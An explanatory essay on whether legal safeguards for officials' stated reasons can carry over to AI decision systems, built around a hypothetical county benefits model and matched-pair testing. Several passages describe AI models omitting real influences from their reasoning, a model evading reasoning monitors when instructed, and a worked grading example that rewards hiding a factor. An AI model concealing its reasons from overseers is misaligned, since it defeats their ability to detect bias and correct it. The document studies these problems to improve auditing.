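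Without any instruction, all five models tended to give the verdict that matched the broad reading, but for a rule about being "ethical and moral", most leaned towards the narrow one. In these cases the reading settled the result, and a reader could not tell from a citation of the rule which reading the model had used. Llewellyn's first pair of canons gave judges the same choice between a statute's text and its purpose.

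He and colleagues next tried to reduce the disagreement by giving all five models the same method of interpretation. They measured disagreement about a conversation by its *entropy*,

$$D = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of models that gave verdict $y$. If the only verdicts are "complies" and "does not comply", $D$ is 0 when all five agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

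They tested twelve methods, most of them based on canons of statutory interpretation, on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Naming a method generally lowered the average entropy, though only a few methods did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. Lower entropy doesn't mean better decisions, because five models can all give the same bad reading. But a stated method gives a reader part of the missing step between the rule and the result. The woman would learn more from "Refused under rule 4, read by its wording" than from "rule 4".

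### What the reasoning leaves out

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the facts that change their decisions. They gave applications for jobs, loans and university places to seven models from 2025. Another model suggested details that might affect the decisions, such as religion, and wrote pairs of applications that were meant to differ only in one of those details.

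The researchers counted the pairs in which the decision flipped. If religion made no difference, about half the flips should favour each version. When the flips clearly favoured one version, the researchers checked the model's reasoning in those pairs. They classed religion as a hidden influence if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of them.

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 decisions over 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair, the applications differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation, but the model called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio insurmountable in one version and outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own.

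In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender. Most of the hidden effects were small, around 3 to 5 percentage points for hiring. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, sometimes to dismiss them as irrelevant.

The method can miss influences because it tests only the details that the second model proposes. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply 40 biases secretly, they detected 34. The method can also mislead if a rewritten application changes more than the intended detail, although they discarded 42 per cent of the candidate details after checking for this. An unmentioned influence is not necessarily improper.

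These were general models making decisions about people, so the results don't measure how well gpt-oss-safeguard explains its decisions. There is little evidence on classifiers that read a policy. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes that developers generally don't test whether the reasoning a safety filter writes out reflects the real basis of its decision.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, studied a more obvious fault in these filters. Sometimes the reasoning identified a request as harmful but the filter labelled it safe, or the reverse. To train a better filter, the researchers had a larger model write rationales after seeing the correct label, so the training examples were post hoc reasons by design. They discarded rationales that misapplied the policy or didn't support the label. They also added a second training stage to link the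 filter's internal processes for reasoning and deciding, because matching text alone doesn't guarantee that link.

The resulting filter contradicted itself less often. But a check for contradictions would have missed that Claude Sonnet 4 left religion out of its reasoning about debt, because its loan decisions followed from that reasoning.

Other researchers put a hint towards a particular answer in a question and check whether a model that follows the hint admits it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models admitted following some kinds of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the overall rate was 69.7 per cent with one automatic grader and 82.6 per cent with another, so a single figure means little without the grading method. The same study found that models' private reasoning acknowledged hints that their visible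 answers left out, which is another reason for a reviewer to ask for the full reasoning behind a short rationale.

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

Developers also monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This differs from checking a cited clause, but both depend on how much the text reveals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to include incriminating information there. The accompanying technical document, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decline "substantial".

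OpenAI noted that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that it had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. Astra was also less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions in OpenAI's tests. But in a September update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting.

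Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can do more of its processing internally before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. OpenAI itself concluded that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

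### Are these models like judges?

Nicholas Caputo, who proposed the dossier for agencies' AI systems, argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that models already act like judges. A judge finds patterns in statutes and precedents and extends them to a new case, much as a model extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt. When the precedents allow several answers, the judge turns to considerations such as justice or policy, and developers try to give models principles that serve a similar purpose. In both fields, people try to bind a powerful decision-maker with words written before the case arose.

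This describes the problem He and colleagues studied well. But precedents are easier to examine than training data. A judge's opinion names the earlier cases, so the losing lawyer can read them and argue that they don't apply. A model's answer doesn't list the training examples that shaped it.

Judges also take an oath to apply the law, and their candour is usually taken to depend on whether they believe what they write. It is unclear what it would mean for gpt-oss-safeguard to believe that a post falls under SP2.a, so any duty of honesty has to fall on the people who build or use the model. Judge McMahon similarly held the government responsible for ChatGPT's classifications.

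Judges in contention for a Supreme Court seat seem to have changed which precedents they cited. A model has no career to protect, but training rewards can still push it towards answers that please its graders. Developers can record exactly what they rewarded, whereas observers mostly have to guess at a judge's ambitions.

A tester can also give the same model both versions of a case, which Spamann and Klöhn couldn't do with their judges. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of the first version, though its answers can vary from run to run. If a thousand websites use the same model, they may all get the same misreading, whereas that many judges would probably disagree with one another.

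The last difference is that a model reasons before it answers, and that reasoning can help produce the answer, whereas Hutcheson wrote his opinions after his hunches. In that respect, a model's reasoning is better evidence of how a decision was made than a judicial opinion is. But OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through rewards, and text that helps a model earn a reward can leave out some of what influenced the model. In the loan example, the reasoning about debt may well have led to the decision, but the sentence about religion had apparently changed that reasoning first.

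## Which safeguards could carry over to hybrid AI systems

Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion on loan decisions by changing one detail and running the models again. Nobody reviewing Wallace, Volpe or Ross could do that. Courts built their safeguards for people, and each one rests on an assumption about how people decide. The table compares those assumptions with a hybrid AI system like the county's.

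| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it assumes about the decision-maker | Does a hybrid AI system fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reasons (*Chenery*) | Lawyers supply better reasons after the decision. | A reason given at the time is closer to the real one. | Partly. A log fixes the time, but the system can choose an outcome first and a citation a moment later. |
| Remand (*Chenery*, *Regents*) | The stated grounds are inadequate. | The decision-maker can think again. | Only if people change the system. |
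| Review on the record (*Overton Park*, *State Farm*) | The evidence doesn't support the decision. | The file contains what the decision-maker considered. | Only if the record covers the model as well as the claim. |
| Bar on questioning officials (*Morgan*) | Questioning burdens officials and discourages frank advice. | Questions are costly and the answers unreliable. | Mostly not. |
| Comparator test (*Miller-El*, *Foster*) | The decision-maker applies a reason selectively. | Similar cases exist and a reviewer can find them. | Yes. A tester can create the similar case. |
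| Listed suspect reasons (Washington, California) | A neutral reason stands in for a forbidden one. | The decision-maker states the suspect reason. | Poorly. The system can use a factor without citing it. |
| Accuracy duty (Regulation B) | The notice names the wrong factors. | Someone can find out which factors counted. | Yes for a scorecard, and partly for a learned model. |

Remand changes the most. The SEC's commissioners could reconsider the managers' shares, but if the county sends the woman's claim back to an unchanged system, it will get the same answer. If the system has a random element, the answer may differ by luck, but the claim still won't have been reconsidered. A court would have to send the claim back to people who can alter the system.

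The benefit is that one repair applies to every later claim. Caputo points out that overturning one biased official's decision does little to improve other officials' decisions, or even that official's next one. He also warns against cancelling everything a faulty system has decided, since this could leave millions of people without a settled decision, including many whom the fault didn't affect. The county could instead run its closed files through the repaired system and reopen those that get a different result.

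### A thousand matched pairs

Suppose the county adds a sentence to rule 4 that forbids considering an applicant's street or building. A tester takes 1,000 old files and makes two copies of each, one with an address in the woman's building and the other with an address two streets away. The system gives both copies the same result in 940 pairs. In the other 60, it grants one and refuses the other, and both letters cite rule 4, because the system cites that rule for grants as well as refusals.

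In 52 of those 60 pairs, the system refused the copy from the woman's building. If the address made no difference and the results flipped at random, about 30 pairs should go each way, and a split as uneven as 52 to 8 would occur less than once in a million tests. If the county receives 500 claims a year from addresses like hers, and they resemble the old files, the system will refuse about 26 of those people because of where they live.

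The address may have had an effect even in the 940 matching pairs. It could have moved the probability of "not ordinarily resident" from 0.80 to 0.95, for example, and the system would have refused both times. The rate of 6 per cent also depends on which files the tester chose. If 150 of the files were close and produced 57 of the 60 changed answers, the system would have changed its answer in 38 per cent of the close cases and in fewer than one in 250 of the others.

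A court that applied *Chenery* would find nothing wrong with the 60 pairs, because the system gave each citation when it decided and never changed it. A court that read only the ordinary file would probably find nothing wrong either, because five months away can support a refusal and the file doesn't contain the other copy. Washington's method of listing suspect reasons would also fail if the county compared the list with its letters, since "not ordinarily resident" is a proper ground. The list would be more useful as a set of inputs for the tester to change.

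The comparator test does catch the problem, and more clearly than in jury selection. A prosecutor can always say that two jurors differed in some other way, but here the tester made the copies identical except for the address. The county could still object that an address carries legitimate information, such as how far the applicant lives from a second home. The tester can answer by using several addresses at the same distance from that home.

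The accuracy duty makes the letters unlawful but provides no way to detect them. In the 52 pairs, a letter that named the factors the system actually used would have to mention the address, and nobody at the county could have known that without running the test.

The census ruling on contrived reasons fits the county's case poorly before the tester reports the result, because nobody there went looking for an excuse. But if officials read the report and keep sending the same letters, they know that the stated reason is incomplete, and the letters come close to pretext. A cautious county might therefore prefer not to test, as a lender might prefer not to learn what length of residence is a proxy for, so the law would have to require the test.

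### Looking inside the machine

The bar on questioning officials is the hardest safeguard to transfer, because its defenders gave several justifications for it and only some of them stop applying when the decision-maker is a machine.

One objection to questioning officials about their reasons was the burden of testifying about old decisions. With an AI system, the county can instead rerun any claim if it has kept the file and the version of the system it used. Frankfurter's comparison of officials with judges doesn't apply either, since rerunning a program doesn't intrude on anyone's independence.

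Many judicial decisions have no single author. A hybrid AI system also has many contributors, including its developers and the officials whose past decisions it was trained on, but a tester can change one component at a time. If correcting the learned component's label by hand changes the outcome, the fault lies in that component and not in the rule layer.

The most serious justification was that officials, like Wallace, may not know their own reasons. This doesn't affect the tester with 1,000 pairs, who never asks the system for its reasons. Caputo calls human minds "true black boxes", whereas researchers can examine the internal activity of a neural network. He hopes they will one day recognise patterns associated with pretext, but accepts that current techniques reveal little about large models. The county doesn't need to wait for better techniques, because the matched pairs use only inputs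 and outputs.

The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (June 2026) argues that courts should not treat AI systems as they treat officials. Courts check officials' procedures instead of their minds because agencies have to rely on fallible people, but agencies don't have to use AI. Officials also swear an oath, and the law protects those who report wrongdoing. The article describes an Arkansas algorithm that reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". A reviewer who presumed that the system worked properly would miss this mistake, but one who could see the inputs would find it quickly.

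The argument that AI is avoidable is weaker than it seems. If the county gives up its system, the claims go back to officials who may also distrust the woman's building, and nobody can test an official by rerunning the decision, as they could with the system.

Even without the bar, the system's developers would keep some protection. A court could let the woman's expert test the software without letting her lawyer question the developer about every email. If the supplier claims trade secrets, Caputo suggests that courts let the challengers' experts examine the material under an order restricting publication. He thinks a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights.

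The last justification was that officials advise more candidly if lawyers can't use the advice against them. Fear of lawyers doesn't affect a program, but training can also make a model's written reasoning less candid.

### When graders read the reasoning

Developers often train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many answers, a grader (usually another program) scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose the grader gives the county's model one point for matching an official's past decision and deducts half a point if the written reasoning mentions the address.

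Because some officials distrusted the building, a model that uses the address matches 90 per cent of past decisions, and one that ignores it matches 86 per cent. The average scores are then:

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Uses the address and always mentions it | 0.40 |
| Ignores the address | 0.86 |
| Uses the address and never mentions it | 0.90 |

Training favours the third model. The penalty was meant to stop the model from using the address, but it only stopped the model from mentioning it. A reviewer who reads the reasoning will find a careful discussion of the five months away and no mention of the address.

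OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, addresses this danger. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. The company wants developers to have one before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, or *chain of thought*. They also recommend storing transcripts of AI agents' activity so that nobody can alter them later, which would help preserve a record for investigators.

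OpenAI's rule on graders resembles the privilege for advice inside an agency, but it restricts reviewers much less. The privilege keeps a memorandum from the court, while OpenAI's rule keeps the reasoning from the grader but lets investigators read all of it. For the county, this suggests replacing the bar on probing with a rule that anyone with a proper interest may examine the reasoning, but nobody may use it to score the model.

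That line is hard to maintain. Suppose the county tries five versions of its model, reads their reasoning and keeps the one that never mentions the building. Even though no grader saw the reasoning, the county has selected a model for leaving the building out of it. It should choose between versions by their results on matched pairs. The model's final explanation raises a similar problem, because developers do grade answers, and a model that learns to omit things from its answers might also omit them from its reasoning.

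Developers can also break the rule by accident. OpenAI disclosed that this happened in some of the training for its recent models, and presented evidence that the accident had not made the models harder to monitor. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. But a county that buys a model can't discover such an accident for itself.

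It is also unclear how much damage ordinary training does when graders never see the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor, and that asking models follow-up questions made monitoring easier. The company later reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now measures, both during training and before release, how well monitors can detect bad behaviour. A buyer should ask for that measurement for the model being bought, since results from an earlier model may no longer apply.

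### Caputo's dossier and deference to audit

Caputo's proposals would put facts like these before a court. His dossier would become part of the administrative record whenever an agency relies on a new AI system for rules or individual decisions. It would describe what the system decides, whether a person reviews every output, where its data came from, how its error rates differ between groups, and how testers tried to make it fail. It would also list the explanations the system can produce and their known limits, and name the official responsible for the system. To cover the problem of graded reasoning, the county would also have to state whether graders saw the model's reasoning during training.

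Agencies would write less for a system that sorts mail than for one with serious consequences, but the total would still be large. By Caputo's figures, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact.

Under Caputo's *material-model-change trigger*, a new version of the model would count as a change to the agency's rule if it changed outcomes, the factors behind them or the groups they affect. The agency would then have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects. Minor updates would need no announcement.

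The agency has to choose measurements that can detect changes in how the model decides. Suppose the county retrains its model and still refuses 30 per cent of claims, but the number of flips in the same 1,000 matched pairs rises from 60 to 110. If the county tracks only the refusal rate, it will miss this change. Caputo suggests comparing the model's internal activity on a fixed set of cases before and after retraining, but rerunning the matched pairs would be simpler.

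Caputo's third proposal is *deference to audit*. Leis (2023) argues in *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000* that courts can't assess an AI adjudicator's reasoning the way they assess that of an administrative law judge, an official who decides formal cases within an agency. Caputo would have courts ask instead whether the agency tested its system thoroughly and had someone independent confirm this. If so, they would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the audit missed.

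Suppose the county's auditors tested whether changing a person's age or sex affected the result, but never tested the address. The woman would have to find the flaw herself, which would be hard because the county holds the system. She would be in much the same position as someone who needs strong evidence of bad faith before questioning an official. Deference would be more reasonable if a challenger could name a factor and have the auditors test it.

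*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, similarly objects that an agency that makes rules with machine learning can probably satisfy the courts by describing how it designed, trained and tested the model, even where this does little for transparency or accountability. In one of the note's hypothetical examples, the Social Security Administration trains a model on past disability decisions and finds it as accurate as human officials in the clearest cases. But a model can match officials by copying their prejudices, and a claimant's address matters least in the clearest cases. The note recommends relying more on public scrutiny after a rule takes effect.

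Courts might not look even that far under present law. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect courts to judge a rule by its evidence and explanation. They expect courts to ignore how the agency used AI unless something makes them suspicious. If the same approach applied to benefit claims, the 60 flips would pass review. Jones and Ünel recommend that agencies disclose which model they used, what they gave it and how they checked its work.

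Caputo himself raises the objection about cost, since his dossier adds to the procedure he complains about. He replies that checking generally costs less than producing, and that an agency can reuse an audit across many decisions. He says his proposal fails if the cost of audits rises in proportion to the complexity of the models.

In the heating example, most of the work might come from checking that each pair of applications is realistic, because running 2,000 applications takes little effort. At two minutes a pair, a person needs about 33 hours to check 1,000 pairs. Testing 20 factors separately takes 667 hours. Those factors also form 190 two-factor combinations, and testing all of them takes more than 6,000 hours. The county could use smaller samples or have another model check the pairs, but then it would have to audit that model too.

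Caputo suggests assigning audits to a mix of internal units, outside government auditors and, for the systems with the greatest effects, a central office. Internal auditors are the easiest to set up, but he warns that they may share the blind spots of the people they check.

### Asking the system for better reasons

Kolt and colleagues propose that AI systems should have to give legally valid justifications for their decisions, as human officials do. They hope this requirement would constrain systems whose work is too complex for people to supervise directly. The idea comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues in *Explanation and justification* for "justifiable AI", which can show that a decision fits society's rules and norms, instead of AI that only explains its calculations.

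Such a requirement would stop the county from refusing someone whom the rules plainly cover, because no valid justification for the refusal would exist. It would not stop the 60 flips, because five months away can justify either answer in a close case, so the system could give valid justifications for opposite answers on two copies of the same file.

The justification becomes much more useful if it supplies the missing step, such as a four-month limit on absences, because a tester can then look for people who were away longer and still got the allowance. For invented explanations, Caputo similarly recommends checking the cited evidence against the file and testing the claimed reason against the system's behaviour in similar cases.

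Some scholars would give up on individual explanations. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the outcomes instead. Gillis and Simons would ask who has to justify the whole system, and to whom. Both approaches would reveal the address effect if someone tested for it. But if a county reported only its overall results, the woman still wouldn't learn the missing step in her own case, which she needs to appeal.

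A simpler proposal is to ask a language model for its steps. *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, by Ping, considers whether this could help agencies meet their legal duties. In *chain-of-thought prompting*, an official gives the model a worked example, tells it to think step by step, or has it break a problem into smaller ones. Ping sets three requirements: the decision must fit the evidence, the explanation must be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the result, and the explanation must match the reasoning the model actually followed, which she connects with *Chenery*.

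Prompting could help the county meet Ping's first two requirements. The model might explain how it counted the five months, and an official could check the arithmetic. But a model that follows its steps can still interpret them differently for different addresses. Ping cites research in which prompting made models more prone to confirmation bias and their fabrications harder to detect, and she concludes that the method isn't ready. Many newer models reason at length without being prompted to, so the first two requirements are now easier to meet, but the third remains a problem.

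### Drafting the opposite decision

The county could also require that whenever its system refuses a claim, it writes the best letter it can granting that claim, citing facts from the file. Zhuang Liu's experiment gives this a little support, since the judges who had to set out the legal basis for both sides resisted their emotions better.

OpenAI's guidelines apply a similar idea to people. According to 卜's Chinese report on them, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team behind a safety case must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it. The team must respond, and any senior leader reviewing the case can stop the training. The dissenter has a real chance of changing the result, which a second letter in a benefits file might not have.

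The opposite draft would be most useful for sorting the heating claims. If the best letter granting a claim has to ignore a fact in the file, rule 4 probably decides the claim. If the two letters are equally good, the rule leaves the outcome open and something else must be deciding it. The county could send those claims to an official and test them first for the influence of the address. In the invented test, this would single out the 150 close files that produced nearly all the flips.

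The drafts would not reveal the address effect by themselves. A reviewer would have to compare the facts in the letters rather than their style. If one model writes both letters, it may leave the same fact out of both. The official would also have twice as much to read, and a county that allowed five minutes for each claim would get little from the second letter.

### Do machines face a double standard?

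Some philosophers object that these demands are unfair to machines. Judges can't reliably report what led to their decisions either, and nobody makes them decide 1,000 matched cases before appointing them. If an ordinary opinion is good enough from a judge, they argue, a comparable explanation should be good enough from an AI system. Asking for more could keep useful systems out of service and leave decisions to officials who make worse ones. Doshi-Velez and colleagues took a similar position in 2017, arguing that the law should for the time being require about as much explanation from AI systems as from people.

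The objection is right that a county is comparing the machine with perfection if it switches off its system because it found 60 flips, without asking how its officials would have done. But the county can test the machine more thoroughly than it tests its officials without requiring a lower error rate.

These systems are quick to test, which is a good reason to test them. Spamann and Klöhn used about 29 hours of federal judges' time to compare two defendants, both generals, and still couldn't tell which judges the defendant had influenced. A tester can run the woman's case once more with a different address to find out whether the address changed the result. Courts accept weaker evidence about judges because they can't get anything better, but that doesn't justify refusing better evidence about a machine.

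The system also decides every claim in the county, whereas an official with a prejudice against one building affects only the claims on one desk. A thorough test of the system therefore costs little for each person it protects.

The errors are also uniform. If 40 officials have different prejudices, the woman can apply again and may reach one who isn't prejudiced against her building. The system will give her and her neighbours the same answer each time. Uniformity does mean that an applicant's chances no longer depend on who opens the file, but the same people bear all the harm from a fault until someone finds it.

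The law already requires much more of lenders than of juries, partly because of what each can reasonably find out, and a county with a stored model can find out a great deal.

The county could also test its officials by sending them invented applications, showing each official only one version, and comparing the refusal rates. The system refused 52 copies because of the woman's building and 8 because of the other address, a net gap of 4.4 percentage points. If the officials refused applicants from her building 9 points more often, the system would be fairer than the officials, and the county would have a good reason to keep it running during repairs. The county would still owe the woman a new decision, because a rerun showed that the system would have granted her claim at the other address.
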